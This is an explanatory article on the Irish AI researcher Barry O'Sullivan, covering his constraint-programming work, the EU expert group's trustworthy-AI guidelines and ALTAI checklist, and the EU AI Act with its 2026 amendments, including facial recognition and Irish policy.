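# Barry O'Sullivan on trustworthy AI, the EU AI Act and AI hype

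## Who is Barry O'Sullivan, and what does he research?

Barry O'Sullivan is a professor of computer science at University College Cork and probably Ireland's best-known AI researcher. He wants binding rules for the harm that AI does now, and he distrusts both the forecasts that it will end humanity and the industry's claims about what it can do. *Approach the topic of AI with 'considerable cynicism', expert says* (Irish Examiner, 2026) quotes from a statement he wrote for the Irish parliament's committee on AI. He complained that people hear often about extreme risks, such as mass unemployment or a threat to humanity's existence, and too little about "clear and present dangers", by which he meant racial and gender bias, damage to mental health, and the wider effects of social media that runs on AI.

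Most of the recent argument is about large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to carry out tasks. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT runs on one, has said it is planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence, the step beyond AGI, is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Some researchers think it would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. In an interview with Jason Walsh (2023), *Thinking about thinking machines*, O'Sullivan called AGI "still science fiction" and expected it to stay so for a long time.

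### Career

O'Sullivan's authority comes from a different branch of AI, constraint programming, in which one states the conditions an answer must meet and lets a solver search for one. He holds Cork's Chair of Constraint Programming. According to University College Cork's *Biography*, he was associate director of the Cork Constraint Computation Centre from 2005 and became director in June 2011. His main research grant from 2006 to 2010 funded work on making optimisation software easier to use, and the next funded work on managing energy in data centres. According to the Royal Irish Academy's *Barry O'Sullivan*, he was also president of the International Association for Constraint Programming from 2007 to 2012. When Insight, an Irish research centre for data analytics, opened in November 2013, he became its founding director at Cork.

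O'Sullivan has also worked beyond his specialism through the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI). Founded in 1982, EurAI represents Europe's AI researchers and promotes the study and use of AI. O'Sullivan joined its board in 2014 as the first Irish member and became deputy president in August 2016, according to Irish Tech News' *Professor Barry O’Sullivan elected as Deputy President of the European Association* (2016). EurAI's own list of presidents shows that he was president from 2018 to 2020. Rise of AI's *Prof. Barry O’Sullivan*, a conference biography from those years, gives EurAI's membership as over 4,500 people in more than 30 countries.

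The European Commission appointed O'Sullivan vice-chair of its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group) in July 2018, according to the Commission's *Barry O’Sullivan*. The 52-member group drew up the EU's ethical approach to AI, and he chaired its working group on investment and policy. So for about two years he helped lead the Commission's AI advisers while also leading Europe's association of AI researchers. Irish Tech News' *Insight’s Professor Barry O’Sullivan named Science Foundation Ireland Researcher of the Year* (2016) had already described him as a keen advocate of ethics in AI. Since the appointment, he has also taken on advisory posts in Ireland and joined unofficial talks on military AI.

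O'Sullivan made his name with work on constraints and algorithms, well before ChatGPT. The Royal Irish Academy also lists machine learning and data mining among his areas, but this does not make him a builder of large language models.

### Three workers, three shifts

*Explanation in Constraint Satisfaction* (Dev Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan, 2021) formally defines the three parts of a constraint problem. The variables are the things to decide, each variable's domain is the finite set of values it may take, and the constraints are the rules that the chosen values must obey together.

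Suppose a café has to give Ann, Ben and Cara one shift each on the same day. The three workers are the variables. Each starts with the same domain: morning, afternoon or night. The two rules are that no two people share a shift and that Ann works earlier than Ben.

Before it guesses anything, the solver removes values that cannot belong to any answer, a step called propagation. Ann cannot have the night, because Ben would then need a later shift and there isn't one. Ben cannot have the morning, because Ann would need an earlier one. That leaves Ann with morning or afternoon, Ben with afternoon or night, and Cara with all three. Propagation can't remove anything else, so the solver tries a value, say the afternoon for Ann. Propagation then leaves only the night for Ben and the morning for Cara. Anyone can check that roster against the two rules in a few seconds.

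Now Ben says he can't work nights, and Cara says she can work only afternoons. The afternoon is the only shift left for each of them. They can't share it, so giving it to Ben removes it from Cara's list and leaves her with an empty domain, which proves that no roster can satisfy all the rules.

Propagation alone does not always get that far. If the only rule is that no two workers can share a shift, and all three refuse mornings, any two of them can still be given different shifts. A solver that compares workers in pairs therefore can't rule out any of the remaining shifts, and has to guess. If it puts Ann on the afternoon, Ben and Cara both need the night, and one of them is left with no shift. The solver then backs up and puts Ann on the night, but now Ben and Cara both need the afternoon. Ann has no third option, so the solver has again shown that no answer exists, this time after two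 guesses. On a large problem, the number of combinations can grow far beyond what any computer can search, and much of the research in the field looks for ways to avoid searching them all.

### The Nerode Prize result

O'Sullivan's best-known theoretical result is about how fast that kind of growth has to be for one problem. If one program on a computer is waiting for a second, the second for a third, and the third for the first, none of them can continue until someone shuts one down. Computer scientists call this deadlock. *The Generalized Deadlock Resolution Problem* (Jain, Hajiaghayi and Talwar, 2005) studies a version of it that occurs in distributed databases.

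If each program is drawn as a point, with an arrow to each program it is waiting for, a deadlock is a loop of arrows. The directed feedback vertex set problem is to decide whether deleting at most *k* points can remove every loop. The obvious method is to try every group of *k* points, but a network of 1,000 points has about 2.6 × 10²³ groups when *k* = 10. Doubling the size of that network multiplies the work by roughly 2¹⁰, or a thousand, and the multiplier grows with *k*.

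A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time *g*(*k*) × *p*(*n*), where *n* is the size of the network, *g* is any function of *k*, and *p* is a polynomial (such as *n*² or *n*³) whose degree does not depend on *k*. The running time can grow explosively with *k* but only polynomially with *n*, so the problem can still be practical to solve on large networks if *k* is small.

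Razgon and O’Sullivan (2007), in *Directed Feedback Vertex Set is Fixed-Parameter Tractable*, posted a proof from Cork in July 2007. Their algorithm builds the network up one point at a time and always keeps a set of at most *k* points whose deletion breaks every loop. When a new point creates a loop that the current set misses, the algorithm adds that point to the set. The enlarged set works, but it may have *k* + 1 members, one too many, and the algorithm has to find a smaller one:

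1. It guesses which members of the old set to keep. There are at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ ways to do this.
2. The other members have to stay in the network, and points from outside the set have to replace them. Once every loop has gone, one can line these members up so that no path of arrows leads from any of them back to itself or to an earlier one. The algorithm doesn't know the right line-up, so it tries them all, at most (*k* + 1)! of them.
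3. For each line-up it looks for a small set of points that blocks every backward path. This is a cutting problem on a network without loops, and Razgon and O'Sullivan showed how to solve it in about 4ᵏ steps, times a polynomial.

Multiplying the three stages together gives a running time of 8ᵏ *k*! times a polynomial in *n*. The journal version, *A fixed-parameter algorithm for the directed feedback vertex set problem* (2008), by the two from Cork with Jianer Chen, Yang Liu and Songjian Lu, improves the bound to 4ᵏ *k*! *n*^O(1), where *n*^O(1) is a polynomial in *n*. The part that depends on *k* is 122,880 for *k* = 5, about 3.8 trillion for *k* = 10 and about 2.7 × 10³⁰ for *k* = 20, so the guarantee is useful only when a handful of deletions is enough.

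In awarding the prize, the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS, 2020) credited the five with the first fixed-parameter algorithm for the problem, and counted the question they had settled among the most important open ones in the field. They shared the award with a 2006 paper by Dániel Marx that had introduced the underlying technique for cutting networks apart. Lokshtanov, Saurabh and Xue (2026), in *Single-Exponential Algorithms for Directed Feedback Vertex Set on Planar Digraphs*, write that the question had been open for nearly two decades before the five settled it. Later researchers made the running time linear in *n*, but it still includes the factorial, and as of September 2026 nobody knew whether a running time of *c*ᵏ *n*^O(1), with *c* a constant, was possible in general. Lokshtanov and his co-authors reduced the dependence on *k* to about 4.24ᵏ for networks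 that can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing arrows.

This work is purely theoretical and gives O'Sullivan no special authority on how AI affects society. His work on explanations is more relevant to that subject.

### Explaining why nothing fits

In *Representative Explanations for Over-Constrained Problems*, O’Sullivan, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2007) asked what to tell people, beyond "no", when a solver proves that their problem has no solution. Their example is a car buyer with a budget of 3,000 who wants a roof rack, a convertible and a CD player, which cost 500 each, and leather seats, which cost 2,600. The manufacturer does not fit roof racks to convertibles.

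The usual explanation at the time was a minimal conflict, a set of wishes that clash but stop clashing if the buyer gives up any one of them. The budget, the roof rack and the leather seats form such a set, since the two options together cost 3,100. Giving up the roof rack isn't enough to solve the problem, because the convertible and the leather seats together also cost 3,100. A buyer who hears only about the first conflict will think it is enough. This small example has four minimal conflicts, and the buyer has to break all of them.

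O'Sullivan and his co-authors proposed showing the buyer which wishes can be kept and which must be dropped. There are five ways to drop wishes so that the order becomes possible but adding back any wish from the second column would make it impossible again.

| The buyer keeps | The buyer gives up | Shown to the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| convertible, CD player, leather seats | budget, roof rack | yes |
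| roof rack, CD player, leather seats | budget, convertible | no |
| budget, convertible, CD player | roof rack, leather seats | no |
| budget, roof rack, CD player | convertible, leather seats | yes |
| budget, leather seats | roof rack, convertible, CD player | yes |

Five rows are easy to read, but the list can grow exponentially with the number of wishes, and 15 wishes can produce as many as 6,435 rows. So the method picks a representative set of rows, in which every wish the buyer could keep appears at least once in the first column and every wish that might have to go appears at least once in the second. Three rows are enough here, but they can't be the top three, because a buyer who saw only those would wrongly conclude that the CD player never has to go and would miss that leather seats fit the budget. O'Sullivan and colleagues proved that a representative set with no superfluous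 rows never has more rows than there are wishes, so 15 wishes need at most 15 rows.

Finding such a set is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as problems grow. In tests on random problems with 15 yes-or-no variables, the new algorithm usually returned far fewer explanations than an existing one that lists them all. It saved much less time when some wish never had to be dropped, because it then had to search nearly everything to confirm this. The example makes it plausible that real buyers would understand three rows better than one conflict, but the tests measured only the number of explanations and the time to compute them.

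Speed has remained a problem. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2023) covers step-by-step explanations of how a solver reaches its answer, and reports that earlier methods could take several hours to explain even simple puzzles meant for people to solve by hand.

### What this kind of AI offers for trust

Dev Gupta and colleagues point out in their survey that recent work on explaining AI has concentrated on neural networks, although constraint researchers have long worked on explanation too. The constraint approach helps people who have to rely on a system's answer, because they can read the rules before the program starts. They can usually check an answer against those rules quickly, without needing access to the solver's inner workings. When the answer is "no", the explanation lists specific rules that particular people can drop or defend. A large language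 model can also give reasons for its output, but those reasons are more generated text, with no guarantee that they describe how the model produced the output.

Someone has to write the rules, however. This is feasible for rosters, timetables and car options, but close to hopeless for recognising a face or summarising a letter, which is a large part of why machine learning took over those tasks. Even where rules are possible, people find it tedious to spell out everything they want, and researchers, including O'Sullivan, have used machine learning to fill in the preferences that users leave unstated. Nobody explicitly chooses a rule learned from data in this way, so someone still has to check that it is right.

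A solver also doesn't check whether a rule is fair. If the café's owner adds a condition that nobody over 50 may work mornings, the solver will produce rosters that satisfy it, and a correct explanation of a failed roster may well list it among the conflicting rules. That makes the condition easier to find than a bias in a neural network, but someone who knows employment law still has to recognise that it shouldn't be there.

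## What did his expert group mean by trustworthy AI?

The European Commission set up the expert group in June 2018. It gave the group nine months to write ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and a year to write policy and investment recommendations for the EU and its governments. Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. By her count, the 52 members came from 28 countries, and 44% were women. They included employees of Google, IBM and Nokia, computer scientists, philosophers, a trade unionist and consumer advocates. The chair was Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a Finnish businessman who also sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. The vice-chairs were O'Sullivan and Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute Inria.

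It is hard to tell which of the group's ideas were O'Sullivan's. The members adopted their texts by consensus, and the first page of the Ethics Guidelines has a warning that not all of them agree with every statement in it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists all 52 authors alphabetically without crediting any passage to any of them. O'Sullivan did make a short statement under his own name at the launch in April 2019, quoted in University College Cork's *EU launches next steps in building trust in Artificial Intelligence*. He called the outcome "unique in the world" because the group had worked down from fundamental rights to four ethical principles, then to seven requirements, and then to a practical assessment list.

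### From rights to a checklist

The group defined trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. A lawful system complies with every law that applies to it. It must also be ethical, because the law can lag behind technology or not cover a problem. Finally, it must be robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a well-meant system can still do harm by accident. The group defined AI broadly, and its December draft includes scheduling, search and optimisation, so a program that fills a café's roster is held to the same standard as one that learns from data.

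The members took their four principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability roughly means that people can find out what a system is for and how it reaches its decisions. To show how a right leads to something practical, the group wrote in its draft that human dignity implies people should make their own choices about their lives, which they can't do unless someone gives them enough information to consent or refuse.

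An engineer can't do much with a word like "fairness", so the group broke the principles down into seven requirements. Suppose a company gets 1,000 applications for engineering jobs and buys a program that learns from the company's past decisions and picks 100 people to interview. A company that took the requirements seriously would have to do roughly the following.

| Requirement | For the hiring tool |
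|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Let recruiters overrule the program, and give someone the power to switch it off |
| Technical robustness and safety | Check that its results are accurate and repeatable, and have a plan for when it fails |
| Privacy and data governance | Know where the training data came from, and protect what applicants send in |
| Transparency | Tell applicants that a program ranks them, and be able to explain a rejection |
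| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Test for bias against women or older people, and make sure a blind applicant can use the form |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Think about who gets shut out of work if many employers buy the same program |
| Accountability | Make someone answerable for mistakes, allow audits, and give rejected applicants a way to complain |

The fairness row is hard to satisfy because definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose 600 of the applicants are men and 400 are women, but only 240 of the men and 80 of the women have the engineering degree that the job requires. To invite the same share of all men and all women, the program must pick 60 men and 40 women. To invite the same share of qualified men and qualified women, it must pick 75 men and 25 women. Both definitions are reasonable, but no shortlist of 100 satisfies both. In the draft checklist,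 the group asked organisations which definition of fairness applied and how they measured it, but it did not choose one for them.

The company also has to know each applicant's sex to run this test, and for disability or ethnicity it would need even more sensitive data. The group recognised that correcting bias can conflict with privacy, and it added a section on such trade-offs to the final version. Organisations are supposed to weigh and document them. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, they should not go ahead with the system in that form.

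### What changed between December and April

The group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and took comments for six weeks. It received more than 500, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Many commenters complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law. The draft had only two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, and it included legal compliance in the first. A company could have taken this to mean that obeying the law was voluntary, like following the ethical principles. The group set up a small legal task force, which made "lawful" a separate component.

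The group reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven, mostly by merging them. It combined human oversight with human autonomy, safety with robustness, privacy with data governance, and accessible design with non-discrimination. Societal and environmental well-being was the only new heading. The group also dropped the draft's fifth principle, beneficence ("do good"), after what Smuha counts among its most controversial discussions. The draft had promoted Trustworthy AI "made in Europe", but commenters wanted the framework to cover any AI used in Europe, wherever its makers were.

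AGI was the most divisive subject. The group's December draft included a short section on long-term concerns, with a note that members had not been able to agree on it. The section named three possible developments: AI with subjective experience, AI that forms its own moral judgments and acts on them, and AGI that builds ever more powerful successors without supervision. A footnote explained that even if designers carefully built human values into the first version of such an AGI, nothing would guarantee that those values survived each round of self-improvement. The draft placed all three developments in the very distant future and acknowledged that their probability might be very low. Because the harm could be very high, it recommended spending resources on reducing the uncertainty.

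By April the section had gone. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines*, which is based on interviews with members, that only a footnote remained. The footnote stated that some members thought superintelligence or artificial consciousness could be examples of long-term risks, while many others found this unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta also report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Smuha writes that the argument lasted until the final hour of the final meeting. She adds that most members accepted that somebody should assess long-term risks, but not that these concerns were real examples.

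Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), was present for this debate. Two other people from the centre advised the group, according to CSER. Tallinn signed the final text, as did everyone else. Klöver and Fanta do not place O'Sullivan on either side, though his later description of AGI as science fiction suggests he would have been comfortable with the footnote.

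### Red lines and ethics washing

Of the group's members, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, complained most publicly about the result. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pushed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, got it removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

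Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members of the group from companies, or 26 including lobby associations, which is half the group. They counted four experts in ethics. Metzinger (2019) called the text "strongly industry-dominated" and complained that it no longer had any non-negotiable red lines. He wrote this in *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides dated the last day of the group's final meeting before the Guidelines came out.

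Some of the softening must have happened before the public saw anything. The phrase "red lines" is already missing from the December draft, which has a section on "critical concerns" instead. The draft is also inconsistent about these concerns. In the chapter on rights, the group wrote that governments should never systematically score citizens. A few pages later it objected to such scoring "especially" when it was disproportionate or broke fundamental rights, which leaves room for scoring that is proportionate and respects those rights.

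The final text does contain a limit of sorts. It treats human dignity and certain other rights as absolute, so nobody may trade them off. Metzinger acknowledges in his own slides that some situations may have no acceptable trade-off. But he seems to be right that this limit differs from a list of banned uses. With such a list, a company knows in advance what it can't build, whereas under the Guidelines the company itself decides whether its project has reached the limit.

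His larger charge was ethics washing, by which he meant that companies hold long debates about ethics to delay laws. Times Higher Education reported in April 2019 that he had told university leaders this was happening everywhere. The group's own timetable gave his charge some support. Klöver and Fanta write that the group had interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because members feared the Guidelines would be late.

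Metzinger still called the Guidelines "the best in the world on the subject", though he also called them a compromise he was not proud of (Häggström, 2019, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). He approved of their foundation in European rights but thought the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had worked with him on some late passages that the group did not adopt, shared his disappointment.

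He also criticised the term "trustworthy AI". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reprints his argument that it is "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. The group had heard this objection during the consultation and added a paragraph explaining that the term covers the people and organisations around a system as well as the machine.

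Smuha gives the fullest defence. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and expert groups have no power to make law, so she thinks people who wanted binding rules were complaining to the wrong body. Plenty of EU law already applied to AI, and no one had announced a pause on new laws. The final text also states that it is not meant to replace or deter regulation. The group decided by consensus, so no faction, including industry, could impose its views. Any member could have published a dissenting opinion, but none did.

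Her point about the mandate is fair. Her point about consensus is weaker, because a rule that stops a faction from forcing text into a document can also help it block text that others want. The rules did allow a vote if consensus failed, but a group with a nine-month deadline has good reason to drop whatever its members can't agree on. The red lines probably disappeared that way, and so did the long-term risks. However, the known objectors to including those risks were academics, and Smuha writes that the disagreement over AGI was often not between industry and everybody else.

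### The recommendations on policy and money

Smuha's best evidence against the charge of ethics washing is the group's second document, the Policy and Investment Recommendations of 26 June 2019. It is also the document most closely connected to O'Sullivan, who chaired the working group on investment and policy, although Klöver and Fanta name Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl as the two members responsible for drafting the proposals. O'Sullivan's later slide presentation, *The Work of the European Commission HLEG-AI*, lists all 33 recommendations by heading. Most are about building up European AI. The group wanted a common research roadmap, more support for computing and data infrastructure, public purchasing that favours Trustworthy AI, and changes to education from pre-school to university.

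Five of the 33 recommendations deal with governance and regulation. In them, the group advised the EU to "evaluate and potentially revise" its existing laws and "consider the need for new regulation". Ní Cheallacháin, in *An EU Approach to AI*, notes that the group preferred a "principle-based approach" and warned that prescriptive rules could hold back innovation. It suggested sorting AI uses into risk classes, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses, and the EU AI Act later made this idea law.

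Some of the detailed recommendations are firmer than the headings. The group asked the EU to consider mandatory traceability, audits and advance oversight for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. It called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, advised against giving AI systems legal personality, and urged stakeholders to "define red lines". These recommendations came from the same 52 people within three months of the Guidelines, and they restored the phrase that Metzinger said industry had removed. They don't fit well with the idea that the whole exercise was a way to avoid regulation, though they were not binding.

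The Commission first responded in February 2020 with a White Paper on AI. Two months later, Metzinger and another member of the group, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

### ALTAI, the self-assessment

The assessment list was the least finished part of the Guidelines. In December the group had promised versions tailored to medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling by police. It ran out of time, and members were reluctant to release a checklist that nobody had tried, so they proposed a public pilot. By the pilot's launch in June 2019, over 300 organisations had expressed interest, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019).

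The pilot ran until 1 December. Organisations filled in an online survey, some gave long interviews, and others shared examples of good practice through the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum. More than 350 participants took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The group revised the list using their feedback and presented ALTAI on 17 July 2020, the month the group's mandate ended. It was published as a document and as a prototype web tool, which O'Sullivan's research centre, Insight, hosts.

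To use ALTAI on the hiring program, the company would assemble a team from across the business. Wahl's *AI High-Level Expert Group Publishes Ethics Checklist* lists the people the group had in mind, including developers, data scientists, purchasing and legal staff, managers, and the front-line staff who will work with the system. The team would go through the questions under each of the seven requirements. Some are sharper than in the first draft from 2018, where one question was whether anyone had planned an audit, possibly an external one. In ALTAI, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI*, the question is whether the organisation has made sure that independent third parties can audit the system. Another question is whether people the system may harm have a built-in way to seek redress.

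A team that answers honestly will probably find problems it had missed, and a recruiter may well notice things that a programmer would not. But the company assesses itself. It can answer no to the audit question and still start using the program immediately, and neither ALTAI nor the Guidelines give a rejected applicant any right to see the answers. Pachl called voluntary guidelines "far too little" for this reason. She wanted legislators to decide who is liable when several companies contribute to a faulty system, and how people can challenge an automated decision.

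## What does he want the law to control?

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, makes much of what was voluntary under ALTAI a legal duty, backed by fines. How much a company has to do depends mainly on what its system is for.

- The Act bans a few practices outright. They include scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unfairly because of it, and predicting from someone's profile or personality alone that they will commit a crime.
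- High-risk systems have to meet detailed requirements. These are systems in a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or policing, or in a safety-regulated product.
- Companies that offer chatbots must make clear that people are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must normally label it.
- Most other software, such as a spam filter, faces hardly any new rules.

A program that shortlists job applicants is high-risk. Its maker has to check the training data for bias, keep technical records, and design the program so that a person can overrule it. The employer has to put competent people in charge of it and tell applicants about it. A rejected applicant can demand an explanation of the program's role in the decision, a right that neither the Ethics Guidelines nor ALTAI provided. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide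 turnover, whichever is higher. But the maker of a hiring program still certifies its own product, without an outside auditor.

Two of the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law without binding anyone, refer to the expert group. *Recital 7* says the rules for high-risk systems should take the Ethics Guidelines into account. *Recital 27* lists the group's seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". Most of them, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency, have binding counterparts among the duties for high-risk systems. The Act largely leaves societal and environmental well-being to voluntary codes of conduct.

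Inside Privacy's *EU Working Group Publishes Draft Guidance on AI Ethics* lists the "critical concerns" in the group's first draft, and the Act also deals with most of them. Legislators banned harmful scoring, required chatbots to identify themselves, and restricted face recognition by police. They left out weapons and the question of who pays when an AI system causes damage. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

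### A law that small firms can't read

O'Sullivan told the Irish parliament's AI committee on 21 April 2026 that the Act went part of the way, but that nobody was sure what it meant in practice. He gave the example of a company on a local industrial estate that builds an AI system and wants to know what it should be doing today. VideoParliament's *Darren O'Rourke Urges Ireland to Tighten AI Risk Rules* (2026) has a recording and a machine-made transcript.

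Without a lawyer, the café's owner could hardly work out how the Act classifies the roster solver. Recital 12 counts programs that draw inferences from encoded knowledge as AI, which seems to describe a constraint solver. But it also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, and the owner wrote all the rules. If the solver does count as AI, and it assigns shifts according to workers' personal traits, it may even be high-risk.

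EU legislators have since conceded much of the point. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, they acknowledge that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance harder than expected. They also rewrote the definition of "safety component" because makers could not tell from the old one whether their systems were high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines on that question only in May 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026).

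O'Sullivan's other complaint was that the Act poorly classifies large language models and other general-purpose AI, which he argued are potentially among the most harmful systems. He thought regulators did know how to deal with medical devices. A regulator can judge the risk of a medical device from its intended use, but the same language model may be used for tasks as different as writing a birthday poem and screening job applicants.

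Legislators responded by adding a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Makers of these models have to document them, with some exemptions for open-source models. Makers of the most capable ones must also test for "systemic risks", reduce them, and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can add others.

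Loss of control is among the risks the legislators considered. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models, alongside weapons development, cyberattacks, bias and disinformation. Some of these risks are close to what the expert group cut from its Guidelines in 2019.

The Act does give general-purpose models a class of their own, so O'Sullivan's criticism is too harsh if he meant that it has no place for them. He has a better case against the way it sorts them. It counts the calculations used to train a model, but a smaller model can still do a lot of harm.

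### The 2026 amendments

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They moved several of the Act's starting dates.

| Duties | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in the 2024 text | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| Disclosing chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | unchanged |
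| Watermarking AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in safety-regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

In April, when the amendments were still a proposal, O'Sullivan described them to the committee as fine-tuning. That description is fair for some of them. For example, the original Act let makers of high-risk systems process the sensitive data needed to test for bias, under strict conditions. The amendments extend this permission to employers who use the systems and to makers of other AI.

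His answer did not address the delay, which is harder to call fine-tuning. An employer who starts using a hiring program in early 2027 will have none of the high-risk duties for most of that year. In hiring, the racial and gender bias that O'Sullivan calls a clear and present danger can keep someone from getting a job.

The amendments made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators whose makers have not taken reasonable precautions against such use. The deadline for compliance is 2 December 2026.

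Even a clear law would not prevent everything that worries O'Sullivan. He told the committee that the people most likely to use AI against the public, such as terrorists and those who fake grassroots political support, don't care about the law. He also warned that systems that comply fully with the Act can still do harm, and that a growing number of people were developing psychosis or other mental illness after talking to AI. McCann FitzGerald report that the Commission, in its first yearly review in May 2026, named self-help chatbots as an emerging concern but concluded that it was too early to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses.

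### Facial recognition

Fox quotes O'Sullivan in *'The fearmongering around AI is irresponsible', says professor* (2023) as saying that face recognition becomes a problem when people have no power to consent to it, and especially when they don't know about it. He argued that most people in a crowd are not criminals, so scanning all of them in real time takes away too much privacy and freedom. He predicted that Europe would probably ban police from using it in real time but still let them identify people afterwards.

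Suppose police cameras scan 100,000 people at a railway station, ten of whom are wanted. If the system spots nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent people, officers get about 109 alerts, 100 of them false. O'Sullivan's argument would hold even without these mistakes, because a perfect system could still record where everybody went.

The ban took effect in February 2025. *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reprints its wording, which covers "real-time" remote biometric identification by police in places open to the public. Police may still use the technology to look for missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to counter a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat. They may also use it to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, including murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the offence carries a maximum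 sentence of at least four years.

A country that wants these exceptions must first pass its own law. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use, although in an emergency they can start at once and apply within 24 hours. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) adds that the Act bans police from using such systems but not companies from selling them. O'Sullivan was right about the general rule, but "illegal" is too strong because the Act allows exceptions.

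O'Sullivan's test was whether people consent, and by that test the ban is narrow. It doesn't cover a supermarket that scans faces at the door, because the supermarket isn't the police, although data protection law still applies. It also doesn't cover officers who search yesterday's footage for people's faces, even though those people haven't consented either. The Act generally requires such searches to be linked to a particular crime and approved by a court or another authority, but these safeguards are part of the high-risk rules, so they now start in December 2027.

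Ireland may not have to follow the ban. It has an opt-out from EU law on policing and criminal justice, and recital 40 of the Act exempts it from the restrictions on real-time recognition where it has not joined the underlying rules on police cooperation. The prediction may therefore be least reliable in O'Sullivan's own country.

### What Ireland could do

Ireland's Department of Enterprise published a profile of O'Sullivan in January 2024, when he joined the AI Advisory Council, which advises the Irish government. The government published its national AI strategy in 2021 and updated it in 2024. A new AI Office is to coordinate enforcement of the EU AI Act. The parliamentary committee wanted the office running by August 2026, but in early July the bill to establish it was still in the Seanad, the upper house.

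Ireland's human rights commission had already warned, in IHREC's *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026), that the oversight planned in that bill might not be independent enough. According to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, the committee wants every public body that uses AI in its services to publish a yearly account of the benefits, the disadvantages and any inequalities it finds. These reports could expose the kind of bias that O'Sullivan complains about, if the public bodies look for it.

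At the April hearing, Darren O'Rourke, a member of Ireland's lower house, asked whether the country should go beyond the Act. Another witness wanted smart home devices and video games on the high-risk list, but O'Sullivan did not suggest any new categories. He argued instead that Ireland is among the world leaders in many areas of AI and that other countries trust it on security matters, so it could bring them together to discuss these issues.

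He was more specific about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. In VideoParliament's *Alice-Mary Higgins* (2026), named after the senator who questioned him, he complained that well-known companies in Ireland don't watch closely enough where their exports end up. He wanted a firm position on this, but warned that export controls can also hurt Ireland, which imports such technology too. Higgins also worried about the Irish public sector's heavy reliance on Microsoft. The short reply, apparently from O'Sullivan, was that this is a question of national resilience, which depends on where the hardware comes from as well as on software and data storage.

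### Weapons

The largest gap in the EU AI Act is its deliberate exemption, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs it. EU governments have kept control of national security, and under recital 24, international law is the better framework for lethal force.

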